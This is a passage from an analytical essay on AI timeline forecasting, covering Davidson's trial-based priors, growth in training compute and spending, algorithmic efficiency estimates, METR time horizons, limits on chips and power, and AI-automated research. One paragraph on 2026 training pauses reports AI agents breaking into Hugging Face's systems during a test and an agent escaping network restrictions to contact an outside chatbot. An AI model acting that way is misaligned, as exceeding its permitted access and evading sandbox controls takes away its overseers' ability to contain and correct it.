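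The start date has a small effect unless it is very early. Starting in 2000 gives an estimate of 4.8%. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, and counting every year since 5000 BC cuts the estimate to 0.2%. But that counts a year in the Bronze Age as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted the years by the pace of technological progress, the estimate rose to about 3%.

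### Counting effort instead of years

The calendar version can't account for Karnofsky's argument, because it counts a year with ten researchers the same as a year with ten thousand. In his second version, Davidson defined a trial as a 1% rise in the total researcher-years since the field began, so a trial takes 100 researcher-years when the total is 10,000 and 1,000 when it is 100,000. He used percentages because ideas tend to become harder to find, and because he thought nobody knew even roughly how many researcher-years AGI would take.

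If the total grows by 4.3% a year, each year contains about four trials. If it grows by 11%, each year contains ten or eleven. Davidson treated 4.3% as normal, since that was the average growth of the American research workforce between 1930 and 2014. He set the chance per trial so that a field growing at that pace would get the same forecast as in the calendar version. Growth in published papers suggested that AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, so each of its years counts as about 2.5 normal ones. The 64 past years then count as 159 failures, and the next 16 years count as 40 trials:

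40 ÷ (300 + 159 + 40 − 1) = 8%

The chance only doubles, although there are 2.5 times as many trials, because faster growth also means more failed trials in the past. The estimate depends on the growth rate, which is poorly measured. Davidson found growth rates from 3% to 21% a year, which give a chance of between 3% and 11%.

Karnofsky was describing a jump in resources more than a steady growth rate, and the same method can handle a jump. Suppose a field grows normally for 64 years, suddenly has four times as many researchers, and then grows normally again. Over the next 16 years, its total researcher-years would rise 4.8-fold instead of roughly doubling. That increase is equivalent to 37 normal years of trials, and it raises the chance of AGI from 4% to 9%. Quadrupling the field therefore slightly more than doubles the chance, which is close to what a forecaster would get by assuming that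 progress rises with the square root of the inputs.

In the third version, a trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to train an AI system. That amount grows even faster, because laboratories spend more and each dollar buys more compute. Davidson started from GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and assumed the price of compute would fall 100-fold by 2036.

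He also had to convert growth in compute into an equivalent amount of research. Over seven years, better methods had cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition result 44-fold, or about 5.5 halvings, while total researcher-years had roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. This gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run then cost $100 million, and about 12% if it cost $100 billion.

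His central result for compute, 15%, is higher than both because he averaged them with figures based on biology. One comparison assumes a 50% chance of AGI once a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years, which he put at 10²⁴ FLOP. Another uses an estimate of all the computation in the evolution of nervous systems, 10⁴¹ FLOP. This second comparison starts counting only when training runs become large enough to test a brain-sized program for two weeks, so there are few failures to count. The biological comparisons, which he called highly speculative, account for about half of the difference between the calendar version's 4% and the compute version's 15%. Growth in compute accounts for the rest. The largest training runs have since passed 10²⁴ FLOP without producing AGI, which is modest evidence against the first comparison.

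| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| **Overall estimate for AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |

For the central overall estimate, Davidson initially gave each version a weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI can never be built 10%. He then shifted weight towards the versions under which 64 years of failure were least surprising. The low estimate uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and ignores compute. The high estimate uses 1/100, mostly starts counting in 2000 and assumes a $100 billion training run. Much of the range therefore comes from disagreement about how hard AGI is, which funding data cannot settle.

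### What faster spending does to the forecast

In his central estimate, Davidson assumed the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2036. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by a large group of researchers, puts frontier runs at about $500 million already and projects that the next ones will cost $1–10 billion. Spending has therefore grown much faster than he assumed.

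The number of trials is the logarithm of the growth factor in compute divided by the logarithm of 1.01. An increase from $4.6 million to $1 billion is 217-fold, or 541 trials. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts and adds the trials from cheaper computing. The last column uses his version without the biological comparisons, and its first and last rows closely match his published results.

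| Largest run by 2036 | Trials from higher spending | Trials from cheaper compute | Total | Chance of AGI, 2020–36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 309 | 463 | 772 | 7% |
| $1 billion | 541 | 463 | 1,004 | 9% |
| $10 billion | 772 | 463 | 1,235 | 11% |
| $100 billion | 1,004 | 463 | 1,467 | 12% |

The rise to $500 million counts as 471 trials. Davidson's $1 billion case spread its spending trials over 16 years, but about 87% of them happened in the first six. If spending on a run reaches $10 billion by 2036, there will be 23% more trials in total than he assumed.

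In this model, each tenfold rise in spending on the largest training run raises the forecast probability of AGI by only about two percentage points. The effect is small because each tenfold rise adds just 231 trials, compared with about 4,100 failures by 2020, counting from a $1 computation in 1956. A forecaster who accepts the model could therefore misjudge spending on the largest run by a factor of ten without changing the AGI forecast much.

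Fast spending can even lower the forecast for the remaining years. If compute has become cheaper at a steady rate, about 645 of the 1,235 trials in the $10 billion case had taken place by 2026. If none of them produced AGI, the remaining 590 give only a 5% chance of AGI in the following decade. Davidson's overall estimate also falls, from 8% to 4.6%, if AGI has not arrived by 2025.

This interpretation of events since 2020 is hard to accept. Investors paid for bigger training runs largely because earlier ones had produced better systems, but the model counts every run only as a failure to build AGI.

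### Whether forecasters allowed for the money

Karnofsky suspected that forecasters had not allowed for the field's new resources. A 2022 tournament offers an unusually direct test of this, because it asked people to forecast the spending itself. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for four months with 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 89 experts. About a third of the experts who answered the AI questions specialised in neither AI nor general catastrophic risk. The tournament closed at the end of October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

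Rose Hadshar, who analysed the results with the institute, reports forecasts of how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. Companies rarely publish their costs, but Stanford's AI Index estimated $191 million for Gemini Ultra, which Google released in February 2024, and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Those estimates use fairly high rental prices. At the lower prices that Denain and Wu assume, the Llama run cost $46 million to $93 million. The superforecasters' median was too low by all of these estimates, and the experts' median was too low by most of them.

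Both groups made a larger mistake about growth. The superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending on the largest run would rise by 6% to 11% a year, and the experts' answers imply 6% to 20%. Even at 11% a year, $35 million would grow to only about $530 million by 2050, which is roughly what frontier runs cost in 2026. In 2023, Epoch AI extrapolated from past spending and expected growth of 34% to 91% a year. That was much closer but still too low, since reaching $500 million in 2026 from its estimate of $60 million in 2023 required growth of about 100% a year.

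Some forecasters were cautious because the record had been stuck near $10 million for several years, far below the $0.2–1.5 billion that an earlier trend had implied for 2021. Others thought that technology companies were cutting costs, or that DeepMind's Chinchilla results had shown that laboratories lacked enough text for much larger models. One suggested that the recent spending "was just researchers showing off". Those who expected more spending mentioned competition between rich companies, or a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Extrapolating the trend in *AI and Compute* would have produced forecasts that were far too high, so some scepticism about extrapolation was sensible in 2022, but many forecasters were too sceptical.

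Hadshar also put the forecasts into a model from Epoch AI that estimates when training runs will be large enough for transformative AI. Transformative AI here means AI that makes the world economy at least 15% larger than in any earlier year.

| Source of the inputs | Model's median date | Model's chance by 2070 | Forecasters' own chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2036 | 76% | – |
| Tournament experts | 2052 | 65% | 16% |
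| Superforecasters | 2065 | 53% | 3.75% |

The growth of spending was the largest cause of the gap between the dates, followed by the pace of algorithmic progress. In this model, misjudging spending growth can shift a forecast by decades. But the last column shows that most of the superforecasters' scepticism had another source. Even with their own low spending forecasts, the model produces a probability 14 times as high as the one they stated. They may have doubted that enough compute would produce such AI, or that any technology could make the economy grow so fast. Correcting their view of spending would probably have moved their estimates much less than the model implies. This fits Muehlhauser's suspicion that people's dates did not depend on such arguments.

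Surveys of AI researchers show a similar pattern. AI Impacts has asked them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their forecast for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The forecast hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, while DeepMind's expenses multiplied and Microsoft began to fund OpenAI. It then moved 13 years earlier in one year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, although Stanford's measure of corporate investment was falling at the time. The respondents seem to have reacted to what AI systems could do rather than to spending on them.

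Answers to these surveys also depend heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about automating every occupation, instead of every task, respondents gave an even chance of it happening by 2116. That was 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, but almost 70 years later than the answer about tasks. The direction of the change deserves more weight in a forecast than any of the dates.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. Karnofsky had predicted an error in this direction, but the finding does not confirm his explanation for it. Experts could have foreseen the spending correctly and still underestimated how well the methods would work. The tournament is better evidence for his explanation because its participants underestimated the spending itself.

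### Objections to the model

Some readers reject the idea of trials altogether. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the model, called the approach "useless". The commenter argued that there is no clear-cut "first trial", and that nobody can say when it happened, let alone give it a probability that bears on every later attempt.

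Davidson accepts that AI research is not a series of independent attempts, but argues that his results barely depend on this assumption. If a forecaster first chooses the chance of AGI over a longer period, such as 10% in the first 20 years, dividing that period into months or years makes almost no difference. He also tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. With the chance over the first 100 years held fixed, requiring two achievements raised the calendar estimate from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9%. The estimates rise because AGI is very unlikely in the first few decades of these models, which moves some of the probability to later years.

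That is a good answer to the complaint about the first trial, but it does not help with the choice between years, researchers and compute, which changes the central estimate from 4% to 15%. That choice amounts to an opinion about what drives progress, and the model provides no way to test it.

A more serious problem is that the model ignores how close AI already is to human ability. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) lists this among the model's main weaknesses and notes that it makes the near-term estimates too high, because the systems of the time were far from AGI. Davidson left this evidence out on purpose, because people disagree about how to measure the distance to AGI and he wanted an estimate that did not depend on the answer. The more readers trust direct evidence about AI systems, the less he advises them to rely on his figures.

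That made sense in 2021, when the omission mainly affected the next few years. By 2026 it could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. The person in isolation would know that laboratories had spent a hundred times more on their largest runs and had still not built AGI, but not how much better the systems had become. Few forecasters would now want to ignore that improvement, so the model has become less useful for estimating a date, though it still helps in working out how much a change in resources should matter on its own.

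The last objection is that money is a poor proxy for insight. The Transformer cost about $2,000 to train, so counting budgets would not have revealed its importance. Davidson's model avoids part of this problem by counting researchers and computation instead of dollars. Paying the same people more, as Meta did in 2025, adds no trials in his model. It also counts percentage increases, which allows for the possibility that later researchers find less than earlier ones did. But it treats all researchers as equally productive, and it estimates their growth from the number of papers, which can rise without more good ideas.

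Another problem is that Davidson's measure counts only the largest training run. GPT-5, for example, would add no trials because its final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute used in AI research, but chose the largest run because it was easier to measure and forecast. His measure therefore omits experiments, which now use most research compute and are the part of the budget most likely to produce new ideas.

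## From spending to computing power to capability

Extra money can lose some of its effect at every step between a laboratory's budget and the abilities of its next model, so forecasters need to know how much is lost at each step.

### Where the growth in compute comes from

Laboratories have increased the compute they use to train leading language models about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At fivefold, compute doubles every 5.2 months, about twice as fast as Sevilla and colleagues found for the very largest models up to 2022. A laboratory with half its rival's compute would be about five months behind at this rate, compared with about ten at the earlier one.

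Most of this growth comes from higher spending. The cost of a training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

If each doubling counts equally, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in computing power and cheaper computing for about a quarter. Computing gets cheaper in bursts. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

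Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run.

| Part | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | about 27% |

Multiplied together, the three rates give growth of 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, because some of the figures are missing for many models. For models with complete data, the product grew 4.3-fold a year.

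Training runs have recently lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, which adds to spending because a laboratory pays for its chips for as long as it uses them. Runs cannot keep getting longer, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a laboratory starting a very long run would do better to wait and start a shorter one later. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects leading laboratories to reach it around 2027. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

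The fivefold trend is less certain for the past two years. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The trend implies a run about ten times as large by now, but laboratories rarely publish the figures needed to confirm it.

Spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Some of the extra money has gone on higher prices. The hourly rent for a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports, so a dollar rented almost a quarter less computing.

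### How fast methods improve

If algorithmic progress lets a laboratory reach the same result with a third of the compute, it can do as much with its chips as it previously could with three times as many. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency.

The most widely quoted estimate of the gain is threefold a year, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. Ho has since raised his best guess to tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate 3.5-fold in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei.

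Other estimates are much further apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at only 1.6-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, puts it at 16- to 60-fold in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
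| Gundlach | Training methods, with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Basic training on text, 2012–23 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Gains in the length of task a model can do | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Amodei, 2025 | His own guess | 4-fold | – |
| Ho, 2026 | All training, as a best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Compute needed to catch up with earlier models | 16- to 60-fold | – |

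With compute growing fivefold a year, better methods account for just over a fifth of the growth in effective compute by Gundlach's estimate, and almost three-fifths by Ho's best guess.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Gundlach leaves out improvements in training data, which may be the largest source of progress. Companies now filter their training text heavily, generate some of it with other models and pay specialists to write examples. The 2024 study leaves out post-training, the stage in which laboratories teach models to follow instructions and reason at length.

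MIRI's figure is high because it measures how fast followers catch up with leaders. A new model can learn from the output of an older, larger one, and researchers usually don't count the compute that went into the older model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability for about 3% of the training compute. Shortcuts like this help followers much more than leaders, who have no better model to learn from.

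Data is also scarce. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that gain repeated every month, efficiency would rise 5¹²-fold, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. Larger samples avoid such absurd results but require other assumptions. Ho's 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, and he accepts Whitfill's criticism that this could have severely distorted the result.

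A range of threefold to tenfold seems reasonable for the leading laboratories. Gundlach's estimate excludes the gains laboratories get from data, and MIRI's is for a different race.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho's 2024 study implied that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the sources of this gain. They removed important techniques from small models and measured how much efficiency the models lost. The techniques they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other papers that the remaining techniques contributed less than another tenfold, which left a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

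Much of the missing gain appeared when the researchers compared models of different sizes. With 10¹⁵ FLOP of training, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, the previous standard design for language models. With 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it was 26 times as efficient. If the trend continues to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain from all the techniques exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the switch to the Transformer and the better balance of model size and training text that DeepMind found with Chinchilla.

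*Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same group, suggests that growing compute may drive much of what looks like algorithmic progress. If so, forecasters who treat better methods as a separate source of growth double-count some of the effect of spending, and part of the yearly gain from methods would stop if budgets stopped growing.

The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result for large models depends on extending a trend 100,000-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also suggests a different reason for the pattern. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected their budgets to keep growing. With a fixed budget, they might look for methods that work at a fixed size, but nobody knows how many of those exist.

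Finding new methods takes a lot of computing power too. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory therefore has to run large experiments to find out which ideas work. This helps to explain why experiments use so much more computing power than final training runs. More researchers might partly make up for a shortage of chips, but when Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this effect in a 2025 study, their results were inconclusive.

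### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues combined these links into a forecast. They measured capability using the time horizon metric from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months.

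In their model, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is experimental compute and A is the gain from better methods. The argument has four steps:

1. Effective compute determines the time horizon, so Y = F(A × C) for some function F.
2. Experiments improve the methods. The yearly improvement in A is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. When β is above zero, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last.
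3. If E grows steadily, A eventually does too. Its growth rate is λ ÷ β times that of E.
4. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant and that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute grows half as fast (for example, doubling every year instead of quadrupling), time horizons take twice as long to double.

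Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, and an earlier estimate of λ ÷ β for OpenAI was about 0.95. With these values, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. If experimental compute also increased tenfold, the time horizon would eventually become 7.7 times as long, because the methods would improve too.

To test whether γ is constant, the researchers needed models that used the same methods but different amounts of compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes that fit this description fairly well. The researchers estimated most of the models' time horizons from scores on standard tests. They measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

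They then plotted time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales and fitted the same slope to all 30 points. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be perfect), but the trend flattened for the largest models. Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had relatively little text for its size and used its compute less efficiently. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

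This is useful evidence for the first step of the model, though it comes from only two families of AI models. The second step, that experimental compute drives better methods, remains an assumption because the test deliberately held methods constant. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers matter too. In that version, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. They did not include AI systems that do research themselves, and they say that their model rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

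The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. AI systems would then be able to do one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 if the old trend had continued. If the systems had to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

A slowdown in compute growth matters more for longer tasks. Going from a time horizon of two hours to one working month (about 167 hours) takes 6.4 doublings, or 3.7 years at seven months each. If compute growth halves at the start, it takes 7.4 years. If compute growth halves after two years, only the last three doublings slow down and the total is about five and a half years. In that case, a one-week horizon (40 hours) would arrive only about six months late, because most of its doublings would come before the slowdown.

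The delay could also be longer than the main forecast suggests. A curve in which extra compute brings diminishing gains fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better (R² of 0.972). With that curve, the delay for one-week tasks is seven years instead of two.

### Did time horizons outrun compute?

Recent models have improved much faster than the seven-month trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The values below for the first four models come from that release and predate a March correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%.

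| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (test) | at least 16 hours |

The correction is far too small to explain the change of pace. A 20% cut removes only a third of one doubling, out of the roughly eight that occurred in two years at that pace. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months.

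Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and METR's time horizons had grown at almost the same rate. We can therefore calculate how fast compute would have to grow to explain each trend. The last two columns repeat the example of a time horizon growing from two hours to one month.

| Doubling time of the time horizon | Compute growth needed | Two hours to one month | With half the compute growth |
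|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold a year | 3.7 years | 7.4 years |
| 4 months | 8-fold a year | 2.1 years | 4.3 years |
| 89 days | 17-fold a year | 1.6 years | 3.1 years |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, from the equivalent of roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to 1.7 million. That growth would explain time horizons doubling every six months. Anthropic, which made the models with the longest time horizons in early 2026, has grown faster. If its spending rose fourfold a year and each dollar bought 49% more compute each year, its compute grew about sixfold annually, enough to explain a doubling time of 4.6 months. Time horizons therefore grew faster than compute, by a wide margin if they doubled every 89 days, but only slightly if they doubled every four months and Anthropic is the right comparison.

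Reasoning models are the most likely explanation. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year, whereas models without this training improved by 6 points a year. The best score has risen at a constant rate since the change, which suggests one large improvement in methods rather than continuous acceleration. If so, time horizons may go back to growing in line with compute once laboratories have used up the gains from reasoning.

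Each doubling may also be easier than the last. Someone who can manage a two-month project may need few new skills to manage a four-month one. AI systems may also have started to speed up their own development. In either case, slower growth in compute would delay progress less than Whitfill and colleagues predict.

METR's current tasks cannot settle the matter, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable and the best models have reached that level. The forecast also uses OpenAI's September 2025 plans for spending on compute, and the company's later plans to 2030 average about a third more per year. But a budget a third larger in every year brings each milestone forward by only a few months, and spending would have to keep growing faster each year to change the forecast by much.

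### What could slow the growth of compute

Leading laboratories have been able to increase their computing power faster than the world's supply of chips grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped laboratories together probably used less than half. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and from then on their computing power could grow only as fast as the world total.

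The world's supply of AI computing power is already growing more slowly than the computing power used by the leading developers. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. This rate is consistent with the growth in big data-centre companies' spending, about 70% a year, and in the computing power each dollar buys, about 1.49-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5). If spending stopped growing, the computing power sold would still rise 1.49-fold a year.

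In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a laboratory whose compute grows fourfold a year doubles the time horizon of its AI systems, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, every six months. Doubling takes nine months if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and almost two years if it grows 1.49-fold. At these slower rates, AI systems would keep improving but would take much longer to manage tasks that take a person a month.

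The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. The calculation supports his prediction of a slowdown more than his timing. Epoch AI argued in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, and the leaders can still increase their share of the world's chips.

Chips are already scarce. Axios reported that even record capital spending was not buying enough computing to meet demand. Greater efficiency does not relieve the shortage, because people use more computing when it gets cheaper. A laboratory also has to choose between using its chips for research and using them to serve the customers whose payments fund that research.

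Power and construction set another limit. A data centre that uses a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, takes around two years to build. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects to have more than ten in 2027, so builders must already have started on most of the sites. Local opposition can stop a project. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects after local protests in the first three months of 2026, according to a count in The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

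The size of a single site matters because it is easier to train a model in one place. The largest site has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Training runs have also become 1.4 times longer each year. Together, these give 4.6-fold annual growth, close to that of training compute. Once runs reach their nine-month limit, laboratories will have to build bigger sites even faster or spread a run over several sites to keep up that pace.

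The next big site, Meta's Hyperion, will not be large enough to keep up the trend. The largest site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta expects Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, which is about 2.5 times as many. The recent trend would give a fourfold increase over that period. Another company may build a larger site by then.

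In 2026 laboratories also paused some of their training for reasons unrelated to money or chips. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

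OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Pauses this short have little effect on a long-term forecast. If time horizons double every four months, a laboratory that loses two weeks ends up with a time horizon about 8% shorter than it would have had. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that the organization was already testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. At the same doubling rate, a year-long pause would mean three fewer doublings, but only if every leading laboratory stopped. The pauses matter more as a sign that laboratories may be unable to use all the computing they can afford until they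 have better control of their models.

### Can AI-run research replace growing budgets?

People who expect fast progress to continue think AI systems will take over much of the research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a detailed model that includes this effect. The model starts from METR's trend, then adjusts it downward for slower growth in compute and staff and upward for research run by AI.

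The AI Futures model separates writing code from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Automating coding helps at first, but researchers soon have more experiments ready to run than chips to run them on. After that, progress depends on better taste, which gets more out of each experiment. Progress then speeds up without more compute only if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

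The group is very uncertain about the answer. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, put his median date for full automation of coding in mid-2032, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2085. He gave a 30% chance that AI far better than the best humans would follow within a year, and a 60% chance that it would within three years.

The laboratories are more confident. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor. Both companies benefit when investors expect such progress. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

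AI systems do more of the work of developing AI than they used to. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. In a comparison Anthropic published, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, added code requiring very high effort on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier.

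But in November, Epoch AI gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. Evidently, the models can do large parts of research but cannot replace researchers.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that AI can progress rapidly without driving its own improvement, and that it can start driving its own improvement before anyone notices an acceleration. Researchers therefore have to measure the strength of this feedback directly rather than infer it from the pace of progress.

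Cunningham and colleagues attempted this. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in human staff or compute. This requires the product of three quantities to be greater than 1:

return to research × research gained from better AI × AI improvement gained from better methods > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic progress divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assumed that both triple each year, which makes the return 1. From Epoch AI's data, they estimated the last quantity at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle quantity must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

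Cunningham and colleagues compared this with Anthropic's experience. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. That works out to a gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The researchers think even 9% is too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research needs computing as well as labour.

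The result is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho believes, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%. The table compares both thresholds with Anthropic's survey and a METR survey of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold.

| Reported gain in productivity | Gain per point | Above 15%? | Above 7%? |
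|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | No | No |
| 2-fold | 4% | No | No |
| 4-fold | 9% | No | Yes |

The feedback would thus be self-sustaining only if both of the most optimistic figures were right, and they are hard to reconcile with the index. If methods improved tenfold a year while training compute grew fivefold, an estimate of 6.5 implies that the index should rise by about 25 points a year, but it has risen by 14. Tenfold annual progress in methods would match that rise only if the leading models' training compute had barely grown since 2024.

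The feedback is probably getting stronger, since recent models help researchers far more than earlier ones. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They consider it more likely in work that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, than in research that depends on judgement. Progress in checkable work could speed up dramatically while the rest of AI still depended on larger budgets.
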